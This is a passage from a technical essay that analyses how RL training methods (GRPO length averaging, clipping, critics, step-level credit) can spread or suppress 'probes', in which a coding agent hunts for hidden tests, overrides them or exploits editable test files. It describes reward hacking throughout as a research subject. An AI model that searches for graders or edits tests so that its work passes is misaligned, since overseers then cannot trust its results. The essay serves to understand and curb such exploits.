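Here $X$ is the largest deduction, $\delta$ is the excess length allowed without a deduction, $s$ is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply it rises in between. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. Failed rollouts keep their original reward.

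For example, with $X=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$, $s=1$ and $\gamma=1$, a rollout 5% over the reference length loses nothing. A rollout 30% over loses $0.5\times0.2/0.9\approx0.11$, and one at twice the reference length loses the full 0.5.

A single probe is usually too short for the length penalty to matter much. If the reference is 100,000 tokens, a 300-token probe adds 0.3% to the length. This lowers the reward by about 0.0017 in a successful rollout that is already between 10% and 100% over the reference, and usually by nothing in any other rollout. If half of the rollouts succeed and all of the successes fall in that range, the average penalty is about 0.0008. By the same calculation as before, the drift would need about 250,000 groups to match the noise, or about 160 of Xiaomi's steps. But a 20,000-token hunt for the tests that takes a rollout from 10% over to 30% over lowers the reward by 0.11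 in each success, and the drift would match the noise after fewer than 60 groups.

The penalty can also create a signal where pass/fail rewards give none. Suppose all 16 rollouts pass and four of them are 30% over the reference length. The long ones get an advantage of about −0.08 and the others about +0.03, so training still discourages the detour after the model has mastered the task. However, Xiaomi filters out groups in which every rollout passes, so this signal remains only if the filter uses the rewards after the deduction. Xiaomi deliberately applies no deduction on hard tasks, where the pass rate is below the threshold, to preserve room for exploration.

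Xiaomi reports that the penalty curbed rapid growth in token counts and improved generalisation. Token counts still generally rose along with benchmark scores over the full run.

By contrast, a time cap doesn't penalize the time spent on a probe if the episode still finishes before the cap. When training Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues stopped each rollout after a maximum time, which rose from two hours to just over five during the run. They point out that two rollouts with the same return before the cap get the same reward, even if one finishes earlier.

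A probe's delay can lose the whole reward in an episode that would have finished just before the time cap, but such episodes are a small share of the total. Suppose 5% of episodes succeed in the last ten minutes before the cap, evenly spread. A ten-second probe would push one sixtieth of these past the cap, lowering the overall chance of success by about 0.0008. The length penalty on the 300-token probe reduces the reward by the same amount on average. The pressure against probing would also change as the cap rises during training.

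Many of Avalon-M1's environments reward partial progress, such as the share of tests passed so far or a portfolio's returns. In these, an agent that is still improving its work when time runs out loses a little reward for every delay, so the time cap discourages probing more evenly. But Avalon-M1's agents work in parallel, and the elapsed time depends on the chain of steps that must run one after another. A probe may add no time if no other agent is waiting for the agent that makes it.

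### Dividing by the length of the response

Length also affects training through the way GRPO averages its updates. The original algorithm averages over the tokens within each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so each token's weight is the rollout's advantage divided by its length, $A_i/|o_i|$. For the same negative advantage, each token in a 50,000-token rollout therefore gets a fifth of the penalty it would get in a 10,000-token one.

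Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified GRPO's division by response length as a source of bias. It favours short responses among correct ones, because their tokens get larger updates, and long responses among incorrect ones, because their tokens get smaller penalties. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems with both versions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect responses substantially shorter. They also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO.

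An exactly neutral probe still nets zero for the same reason as before, as long as it doesn't change the rollout's length either.

When a probe slightly lowers the pass rate, the bias can make training encourage it instead of discouraging it. Suppose again that the model probes in a tenth of its rollouts, and that probing lowers the pass rate from 50% to 49%. Rollouts that probe and then fail are 60,000 tokens long, because one fruitless search leads to others, and all other rollouts are 50,000. With equal weight on every token, the average credit is −0.009 for a rollout with the probe and +0.001 for one without, so training discourages probing. Dividing each token's weight by the length of its rollout, in units of 50,000 tokens, changes the average credit for a probing rollout to +0.033. Training now encourages probing, because the longer failures count for less than the successes. In this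 example, failures after probing need to be only about 4% longer than other rollouts to offset the one-point drop in pass rate.

This depends on the probe making failures longer. If the agent is stuck and would have produced a long failure anyway, the lower weight applies with or without the probe and doesn't favor it. There is some evidence that failures run long. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base, another small model, was trained with GRPO. It didn't examine what the extra tokens contained, so it can't show whether searches like these contribute.

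*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias isn't very significant in GRPO training, because correct and incorrect samples contribute about equally to each step. It argues that the bias is more serious in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of whole responses. This may be right about average length, but a balance across all tokens doesn't guarantee a balance for a particular action that makes failures longer but not successes.

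Many people who train agents no longer use the original averaging. Xiaomi sums the updates from all tokens in a group and divides by the group's total length, so each token of a probe counts as much in a long failed rollout as in a short one. Xiaomi chose this to keep responses from growing too quickly.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for training agents inside the software that runs them, went back to dividing by the length of each rollout. The paper agrees that giving every token equal weight is sound in theory, but reports that a batch with many long failures could make training unstable. On a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, with advantages calculated per rollout in both cases, the best validation score was 33.1% with equal weight per token and 38.2% with averaging within each rollout. The randomness of the model's choices also rose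 more slowly with averaging. Long failures are also the rollouts in which switching from averaging to equal weighting would most increase the penalty on a probe.

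## Why might a probe spread without helping on the task at hand?

The calculations so far gave the probe its own parameter and considered only its effect on one task. A real model uses the same weights for every decision, and a training run mixes thousands of tasks, so updates to other decisions and rewards on other tasks can also change the probing rate. The calculations also left out the clipping rule in PPO and GRPO, which can make a behavior more or less common even when the reward carries no information about it.

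### A working style that brings probes with it

Suppose the agent adopts one of two styles early in the date-parser task. In the thorough style it explores the repository before editing anything, and in the quick style it goes straight to the parser. It searches for the test file more often in the thorough style, but within each style the search doesn't affect the result.

| Style | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Probing rate |
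|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Quick | 70% | 20% | 5% |

The overall probing rate starts at 12.5%. Training favours the thorough style because it passes more often. Once the model works thoroughly in 90% of rollouts, the overall probing rate rises to 27.5%, even though the rate within each style hasn't changed.

Searches in thorough rollouts get positive credit. The average reward is 0.26, so a thorough rollout gets an average advantage of +0.14 before any division by the standard deviation. But thorough rollouts without a search get the same +0.14, so training doesn't reinforce searching over not searching. Across all rollouts, those with a search pass 34% of the time and the others 25%, which would again wrongly suggest that searching helps.

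A slight drop in the pass rate does little to prevent the rise. If searching lowers the pass rate of the thorough style by one percentage point, the expected push against searching is about 0.0006, compared with about 0.042 in favour of the thorough style. Probing would first become more common, then slowly decline after the thorough style had taken over. If the quick style passed more often instead, probing would fall along with the thorough style.

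There is good evidence that outcome rewards can make a whole style of answering more or less common. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model specialised in maths. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, although it couldn't run the code. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28%. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the others, but that doesn't fit the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, code became more common at first. It then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, to 47% of answers after 150 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative, started with code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate without it, and the same reward made it use less code.

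A further experiment tested whether the style itself caused the better results. Forcing every answer to begin by announcing a solution in Python raised the mathematics model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. Answers in this style can also include an "output" that the model made up, because no program was run. The experiment shows that the style as a whole helps this model, but not that the made-up outputs do. Those outputs could spread with the style whether or not they help, just as a search for the test file could spread with thorough debugging.

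### Updates that spill over from similar actions

Gradient coupling could spread a probe even if the probe never appears in the same rollouts as the useful behaviour. An update that makes a good action more likely changes weights the model also uses elsewhere, so it can make a similar-looking bad action more likely too. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why repeated actions persisted in ALFWorld even though they appeared more often in failed trajectories.

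ALFWorld is a good place to look for coupling because each prompt adds little more than a new observation to the previous one, and the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Liu and colleagues found that its prompts are much more alike than the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. When they took a single gradient step on one example from the agent's trajectories, the probability of the action in another example shifted noticeably, especially when both examples involved the same action in different situations. By the same reasoning, reinforcing a useful look at the visible tests might also encourage a coding agent to search for the hidden ones, because the commands and their contexts are so similar.

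Liu and colleagues also tracked a wider set of actions through training and used DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, to label each one good or bad. The agent came to take some bad actions less consistently and others more consistently. Its consistency in bad actions began to fall only after it had become fairly consistent in good ones, and it continued to take some bad actions very consistently.

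The repetition result has another possible explanation. The share of repeated actions that the model chose consistently rose, but this can happen simply because training makes a model more predictable in everything it does, even if it repeats itself less often overall. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work, though, in which the number of repetitions also increased after GRPO. Their single-step test shows that updates spill over between similar examples, but not that spillover caused the growth over a whole run.

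To describe how coupling competes with ordinary training, they treat it as a constant push $c$ in favour of the flawed action. The action's own results push back with the strength given by their lemma, so the net push is

$$c-r\,q(1-q),$$

where $r$ is the added risk of failure and $q$ the probability of the action. The self-correction $r\,q(1-q)$ is strongest at $q=0.5$ and vanishes as $q$ approaches 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues call the region below 0.5 safe, because the correction strengthens when the action becomes more common. Above 0.5 the correction weakens as the action spreads, and they warn of a runaway increase.

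If a probe lowers the success rate by one percentage point ($r=0.01$) and the push is $c=0.0009$, the two forces balance at $q=0.1$ and $q=0.9$. The correction starts to weaken once $q$ passes 0.5, but the probe keeps becoming more common only if it starts above 0.9. From any starting point below 0.9, it moves towards 0.1. If the push is greater than $r/4$, here 0.0025, it exceeds the correction at every value of $q$, and even a rare probe keeps becoming more common. For a neutral probe, $r=0$, so there is no correction and any constant positive push makes the probe more common.

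This push weakens during training, though, because it comes from the advantage of the good action, which shrinks as that action becomes more common. Suppose the good action raises success by 20 percentage points, a tenth of its update spills over to the probe, and the probe has a probability of 10% and lowers success by one point. The spillover then outweighs the probe's own correction until the good action's probability reaches about 95%. After that, training starts to remove the probe, but slowly, as with any action that lowers success only slightly. If the probe doesn't affect success, the spillover still fades, but nothing reverses the increase it has already caused.

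Coupling can also make a probe less common. If fruitless searches of many kinds appear mostly in failed rollouts, the updates that discourage them may also discourage searches for the grader. Whether coupling spreads or suppresses a probe depends on which behaviours the model represents as similar.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to make good and bad actions less similar inside the model. They train the agent on a second task, in which it has to judge whether an action is good, and reward it with a GRPO-style objective for judging correctly. A step counts as bad if the same observation comes up again later, since this suggests that the step achieved nothing. The final step of a successful episode counts as good, and DeepSeek-V3 identifies further good examples. After the same supervised warm-up, the extra task raised mean success rates for both model sizes they tried:

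| Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with the judging task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 80.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ScienceWorld | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 89.7% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 57.7% | 63.5% |

ScienceWorld is a similar text environment based on school science experiments. In ALFWorld, the smaller model improved most on unfamiliar types of task, from 69.7% to 81.5%. Training took about 30% longer, but after three quarters of the updates the modified run had already passed ordinary GRPO's final result on those tasks.

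These gains are consistent with the coupling account, and a separate measurement showed that updates spilled over less between good and bad examples. But the judging task also uses labels from a larger model, which could improve the agent in other ways. The warm-up mattered much more than the judging task. Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO succeeded on 85.1% of the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with the warm-up and 48.4% without it. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this to the self-correction, because a warm-up can make flawed actions rare before reinforcement learning begins. That would help more with a probe that hurts task performance than with one that has no effect on it.

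Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition that covers both coupling and the shared style. They ask when rewarded wrong answers make up a growing share of all rewarded answers. Their derivation uses only the fact that both kinds of answer get the same reward, so it also applies to successful rollouts with and without a probe. Let $v_P$ be the average gradient of the log-probability for successful rollouts with the probe, $v_C$ the same for successful rollouts without it, and $v_F$ the same for failures. Let $h$ be the share of successes that contain the probe. With exact gradients and plain rewards, that share grows when

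$$(v_P-v_C)\cdot(v_C-v_F)+h\,\lVert v_P-v_C\rVert^2>0.$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the changes that make clean successes more likely than failures also favour probing. The second term is never negative and reflects the reward that probing rollouts already receive. For a neutral probe with its own parameter, the first term is $-q$ and the second is $+q$, so they cancel to zero as before. If the probe shares weights with useful behaviour, the first term can be larger than $-q$, and the probe then spreads through the credit assigned to other actions.

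### Clipping and the habits a model already has

If the reward is random, every action is a neutral probe, so the earlier calculation predicts no systematic change in any habit. Shao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Code appeared in 82% of answers after 150 training steps and in as many as 95.6% later.

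Other reward probabilities, including 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, also produced gains of 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero produced no gain, as expected, because every answer then gets the same reward. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse when trained on random rewards.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is the clipping rule that GRPO takes over from PPO. For each token, the trainer compares the current probability with the probability when the model wrote it, and maximises

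$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

A token stops contributing to the gradient once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ if the advantage $A$ is positive, or once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$ if $A$ is negative. The ratio can move away from 1 only because the trainer makes several updates with the same rollouts. In these runs, each training step made eight updates from a batch of 1,024 rollouts, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.2.

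With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average while the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one stays within the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability and keeps those that lower it, so the average update lowers it. Below the lower limit, the average update raises it. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, while a token with a probability of 0.02 hits it at 0.024.

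For a yes/no decision, the same rule favours whichever option is already more common. Suppose the model probes 10% of the time, with limits at 8% and 12%. In log-odds, the lower limit is 0.245 away and the upper limit is only 0.205 away, so random changes of equal size hit the upper limit first. The corrective push is also stronger at the upper limit. On average, this makes the probe rarer. If the model probes 90% of the time, the effect reverses and the probe becomes more common. Clipping could therefore reinforce a probe that is already common, but it can't explain how a rare one becomes common.

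Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, or changed either of two batch sizes so that each rollout was used only once. With clipping, code use and accuracy rose together, and the average probability of the model's tokens went up. Without clipping, that probability stayed roughly constant and there was no robust improvement. But runs with clipping switched off varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved by chance. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in February 2026 they revised the abstract of *Spurious Rewards* to give clipping bias as the explanation. The paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same explanation.

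Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that clipping caused the gains in accuracy. When they repeated the random-reward training with the same settings, runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

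That ratio doesn't rule out an effect on habits. With random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, while a bias accumulates. If the correction always had the same direction and that maximum size, it would match the accumulated noise after about 300 independent contributions, and each batch has 1,024 rollouts. The experiments by Chen and colleagues also support a weaker version of the clipping account. The model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its options, fell steadily with clipping but could rise without it.

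Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, provided that a few tokens hold most of the probability, as is typical of pretrained language models. With the usual equal limits, training on random rewards lowered entropy overall in several model families. Trainers can therefore weaken the bias by raising the upper limit, as some GRPO variants already do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar tendency in a simple choice problem with no language model, where GRPO drifted towards options that were already likely but the basic policy gradient did not.

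Noise slightly raises the average rate of a rare probe. If a random update is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of a 10% probe by 0.5, the probing rate becomes 15.5% or 6.3%, which averages 10.9%. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' analysis of two options without clipping, in which entropy rises on average when the rarer option has a probability below about 18%. The effect depends on the square of the step size, so it is tiny for a single small update.

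Much of the remaining debate is about whether the model got better at mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and considers the question open. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that training the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems produced steady gains only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the model Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards showed no discernible improvement on LiveMathBench, which it treats as uncontaminated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that understated starting scores inflated the reported gains. Chen and colleagues respond to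 the contamination argument by reporting similar gains in a stronger Llama-based model, though they note that both its base model and the teacher model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500.

These objections weaken the claim about accuracy more than the claim about habits. Contamination could explain why more answers were right but not, by itself, why the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Chance drift could explain that rise, particularly since runs with random rewards vary so much. The rise also doesn't always occur. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B use less code, while random rewards did not significantly reduce its code use. That result fits the simpler prediction that a habit stays in place when the reward doesn't depend on it.

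### Probes that pay off on other tasks

A probe can be useless or harmful on nearly every task and still raise the average reward over a training run. Suppose a fraction $f$ of environments has a loophole. In those, the probe raises the chance of reward by $g$, and in all the others it lowers the chance by $c$. If the model has a single tendency to probe everywhere, the probe's average effect on reward is

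$$f\,g-(1-f)\,c.$$

Suppose 2% of environments have loopholes, and the probe raises the pass rate by 50 percentage points there but lowers it by half a point elsewhere. The average change is $0.02\times0.5-0.98\times0.005=0.0100-0.0049\approx+0.005$, so training would encourage the probe even though it does harm in 98% of environments. For a gain $g$ and a loss $c$, the probe breaks even when the share of environments with loopholes is $f=c/(g+c)$, which is about 1% here. If the probe lowered the pass rate elsewhere by a full percentage point, the gain would barely exceed the loss.

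GRPO's division by the standard deviation can further increase the gain from probing relative to the loss. Suppose the model probes in a tenth of its attempts. The tasks with a loophole are hard, and it passes them 5% of the time without the probe and 55% with it. It passes about half of its attempts at the other tasks. The gain on the loophole tasks is then about twice the loss on the others without the division, and about 3.4 times the loss with it if groups are large.

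A single group can have a large effect on probing. If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. Chen and colleagues use the general form, $\sqrt{G-1}$, as an upper limit on the size of an advantage in a group of $G$. If the successful rollout is also the only one that probed, and the probing rate is 10%, the group pushes the log-odds of probing up by about 0.24 per rollout. An ordinary group, in which half the rollouts pass and probing lowers the pass rate by half a percentage point, pushes them down by about 0.0009 on average. The group with one success therefore offsets about 280 ordinary groups.

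This comparison applies only to probes that make the task solvable, since a neutral probe's chance successes cancel out over many groups. Without such a probe, all 16 rollouts on a very hard task would usually fail, and the group would provide no training signal.

The model has to find the loophole first. At a probing rate of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a probe. If 2% of environments have a loophole, about one group in 3,100 contains a probe in an environment that has one. That is roughly once in 100 updates at the scale of the FrogNano run and once in every two training steps at Xiaomi's. The model may also fail to exploit a loophole that a probe finds. Even when every task had a loophole, only two of the eight models that Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Countdown-Code* learned to exploit it through reinforcement learning alone.

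The calculation also assumes that the model can't distinguish in advance between environments with and without a loophole. If it can, training will encourage the probe where there is a loophole and discourage it elsewhere, and the probing rates in the two groups will separate. Often, though, the only way to find out whether the test file is editable is to try to edit it. A quick check at the start of every task then earns more reward on average. Similar prompts also slow the separation, because updates from one environment affect behaviour in others. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, this transfer was strong enough that a model learned to switch tools on a rule where it had never tried the switch.

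Probing can also raise the average reward without exploiting a loophole. Suppose 30% of coding tasks come with visible tests, and looking for them raises the pass rate by 3 percentage points because they show what the code should do. On the other 70%, the same search finds nothing and lowers the pass rate by half a point. The average effect is $0.009-0.0035=+0.0055$, slightly more than in the loophole example. A trainer who fixed every loophole would therefore still be rewarding the search, including on tasks where the only tests to find are the hidden ones.

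## Would PPO's critic or step-level credit tell the probe from the solution?

GRPO can separate the probe from the fix only by comparing many rollouts. PPO can also use its critic, which predicts the chance of success from each point in the episode. If the prediction stays the same when the agent searches for the test file, the search did not contribute to the reward. Other methods get similar information by running several continuations from one point, or by finding points that several rollouts share.

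### Two ways to use the critic's predictions

PPO turns the critic's predictions into advantages with a formula called *generalised advantage estimation*. Let $V(s_t)$ be the prediction at point $t$, $r_t$ the reward received there (zero until the end of the episode) and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Zhang gives the standard form:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

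Without discounting, each $\delta$ is the change in predicted success from one point to the next. The last $\delta$ is the actual reward minus the last prediction. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly later changes count towards earlier actions.

With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, all later changes count in full and the predictions in between cancel. A probe therefore gets the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, the critic's prediction just before the probe, so it still gets credit when the episode succeeds. With $\lambda=0$, only the immediate change counts. If the critic is exact, a neutral probe then gets zero whether the episode passes or fails.

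Suppose the critic estimates the date-parser agent's chance of success at 0.5 before it touches the tests, 0.5 after the failed override, and 0.9 once it has found the wrong leap-year condition. The agent corrects the condition and the tests pass. At a 0.5 chance of success, half of a large GRPO group would pass, so each passing episode would get an advantage of +1.

| Step | Predicted success | Credit with λ = 0 | Credit with λ = 1 | Credit under GRPO |
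|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the tests and failed override | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Finding the wrong condition | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Correcting it | 0.9 → pass | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1 |

With $\lambda=1$, the probe gets the same credit as finding the bug, +0.5. GRPO would also give both +0.5 before dividing by the standard deviation, so this critic changes the credit only for the correction.

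If the agent makes a mistake in the correction and the tests fail, $\lambda=0$ still gives the probe 0 and the discovery +0.4, and it gives the faulty correction −0.9. With $\lambda=1$, the probe and the discovery both get −0.5. GRPO gives −1 to everything.

A neutral probe averages zero over passes and failures in all three columns. An exact critic with $\lambda=0$ removes the noise. If a model probes 10% of the time and the probe lowers success by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, the expected push on the log-odds of probing is −0.0009 with or without a critic. With $\lambda=0$, a rollout with the probe gets an advantage of −0.009 and a rollout without it gets +0.001, and both discourage probing. The drift then exceeds the noise within a single group of 16, compared with about 1,700 groups for outcome credit.

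The drift is no larger, though, so halving the probing rate would still take about 1,000 updates. A perfect critic would stop lucky successes from spreading a probe, but it would hardly speed up the removal of a probe that is only slightly harmful.

If the probe helps, an accurate critic gives it positive credit. Suppose the search finds the hidden tests and predicted success rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With $\lambda=0$, the search gets +0.3, and the discovery and the correction get +0.1 each. This credit is accurate because the agent is more likely to pass after the search. The critic's training target is the reward, which is the same whether the agent worked out the fix or read it off the tests. Less noise in the credit would also let the model learn the exploit from fewer examples.

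An accurate critic can even give credit to hack attempts that fail. In the earlier example, 2% of environments had a loophole and the average benefit of probing was about half a percentage point. If the transcript doesn't show which environments have one, the best prediction after the model writes the command, but before the result comes back, is about half a point higher than it would be without probing. An implementation that calculates the advantage at that moment would give the attempt a small positive credit in every environment, including the 98% where probing does harm.

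### Why real critics fall short

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested PPO's critics on mathematics problems. They estimated the probability of success at each step of a solution by running 256 continuations from it. They then sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. With DeepSeekMath 7B, an open-weight mathematics model, the critic picked the best step about as often as random guessing would for most of the training run.

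The critic's explained variance, a standard measure of how well its predictions fit the rewards, was between 0.7 and 0.9, so it was not simply undertrained. A critic can do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones. To assign credit for a probe, it must tell apart two next steps on the same problem, which is a much smaller difference.

Even late in training, only about 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. A probe that lowers the chance of success by one percentage point changes the true value by only 0.01. The errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic does better on early steps because they resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied later ones. If the same holds for coding agents, the critic would be least reliable for probes late in a long episode.

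With $\lambda=0$, these errors enter the update directly. The push on the log-odds of probing becomes $q(1-q)$ times the difference between the critic's predictions after probing and after not probing, regardless of the true success rates. In the earlier example of the thorough and quick styles, rollouts with a search passed 34% of the time and the others 25%, although searching had no effect. A critic that had learned only those two averages would predict a higher pass rate after a search, and one-step credit would then favour searching by almost 10 points.

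With $\lambda=1$, the same crude critic does no such harm on average, because the trainer subtracts the same prediction whichever option the model chose. But this setting also gives the probe a share of the credit for the outcome.

Intermediate values of $\lambda$ don't offer an easy compromise in long episodes, because the weight on later changes in predicted success shrinks with every token. At $\lambda=0.95$, a change 100 tokens after the probe adds only 0.6% of its size to the probe's credit. If the agent finds the bug several thousand tokens later, the probe's credit depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions immediately after the probe.

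Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with sampling. From each step, it runs nine new continuations and uses their average reward to predict the final reward. This prediction is right on average by construction. On the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 42.8% with ordinary PPO to 46.0% for DeepSeekMath 7B, and from 18.1% to 23.0% for the smaller RhoMath 1.1B. These gains show that better credit helps a model solve problems, but a model could improve this way without dropping any useless steps. The paper's finding more relevant to probes is that, at least in mathematics, most steps in the solutions had little or no effect on the chance of success.

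Nine continuations are too few to judge a single probe. When half of the continuations succeed, their average has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.24. A neutral probe would therefore typically get credit of about ±0.24 instead of zero. That is less noisy than the ±0.5 from the outcome, but still far too noisy to detect a probe that lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. Reducing the noise to one point would take about 5,000 continuations before the probe and another 5,000 after it.

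Later experiments with agents don't show a consistent advantage for learned critics either. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate on ALFWorld of 54.4% for PPO and 72.8% for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports PPO and GRPO within a point of each other on two question-answering benchmarks. Zhang's survey recommends treating a critic's predictions as proxies for an action's contribution until someone has checked them against real continuations.

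### Credit where rollouts share a beginning

GRPO already makes one comparison of this kind without a critic. In the earlier group of eight, the credit on a probe summed to zero when two of the four probing rollouts passed. If those four rollouts also share every token through the search for the test file, their updates on the search cancel exactly.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove this in general in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. Whenever several rollouts share a beginning, GRPO's total update is the same as if each shared token had received the average reward of those rollouts. In this sense, GRPO contains a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps. The proof assumes that the trainer weights every token equally and uses each batch for only one update, so clipping has no effect.

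The theorem restates what GRPO already does, so it adds no information about the probe. How fine the credit is depends on how long the shared beginnings are. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap, though an overlap can be just the first few words. The overlapping share of each rollout grew during training.

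Coding agents usually write some reasoning before each command, and rollouts stop sharing a prefix at the first word that differs. A search for the tests in the first turn might fall inside a shared prefix. By the tenth turn, each rollout will almost certainly have diverged from the others, so its tokens get the credit of the whole episode. A neutral probe's expected update is still zero there, but positive and negative credit must cancel across many rollouts and updates instead of within one group.

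Sullivan and Koller also propose a variant, λ-GRPO, that counts each shared beginning once instead of once per rollout. This would weaken both the credit and the penalty for a probe that many rollouts begin with.

### Returning to the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, looks for repeated environment states instead of repeated text. It gathers all the actions that a group's rollouts took from the same state and compares their discounted returns, so a success counts for less the more steps it takes to arrive. This comparison gives each action a step-level advantage, which the trainer adds to the usual advantage for the whole episode.

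Feng and colleagues illustrate it with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. From the same page of search results, one agent opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. Another agent clicks through to the next page and fails. If buying the right product takes one more step after opening it and the discount factor is 0.95, the return is 0.95 for opening the right product, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for going to the next page. Subtracting their average gives advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. Opening the wrong product gets less credit than opening the right one, but its credit is still positive. The episode-level advantage then adds the same amount to both.

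If half of the episodes succeed soon after a probe that takes one extra step, discounting lowers the probe's expected return by up to 2.5 percentage points. The reduction is much smaller early in a long episode. With 60 turns to go, a success is discounted to less than 0.05, and the extra step lowers expected return by only about 0.1 percentage points before any division by the standard deviation.

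Applying GiGPO to a coding agent also requires deciding what counts as the same state. If the state includes the transcript, almost no states repeat after the first turn, and if none repeat, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. If the state includes only the files, reading the parser leaves it unchanged, so the method would compare an action taken before the agent understood the bug with one taken after. A search of the test directory could then be rated worse than a correction because it came earlier. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to detect in complex environments and suggest matching similar ones.

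Resets create repeated states on purpose. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) returns to a step in a failed rollout and samples a new group of continuations from there. One version chooses the step at random, and the other has the model look for its first mistake. The trainer compares the continuations with each other and updates the model only on the new tokens, leaving out the beginning they share.

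Resetting just before a probe would directly compare probing with not probing, but these methods reset only failed rollouts, so they never re-examine a probe in a successful one. Even in a failed rollout, the model picks the reset point by locating the mistake that caused the failure, so it is unlikely to pick a harmless search. A probe before the reset point is part of the shared beginning, so it gets neither credit nor penalty from the new group. The trainer also keeps an ordinary GRPO group from the start of the task, in which a probe in a successful rollout still gets full credit.

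Samanta and colleagues report that the version in which the model locates its own mistakes learned two to three times faster than GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and reached a higher pass rate. According to the theory behind the method, resets are most useful at points where a different action would have done substantially better. Skipping a neutral probe wouldn't improve the result, so choosing reset points this way makes the method efficient but also directs it away from such probes.

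### Replaying the decision itself

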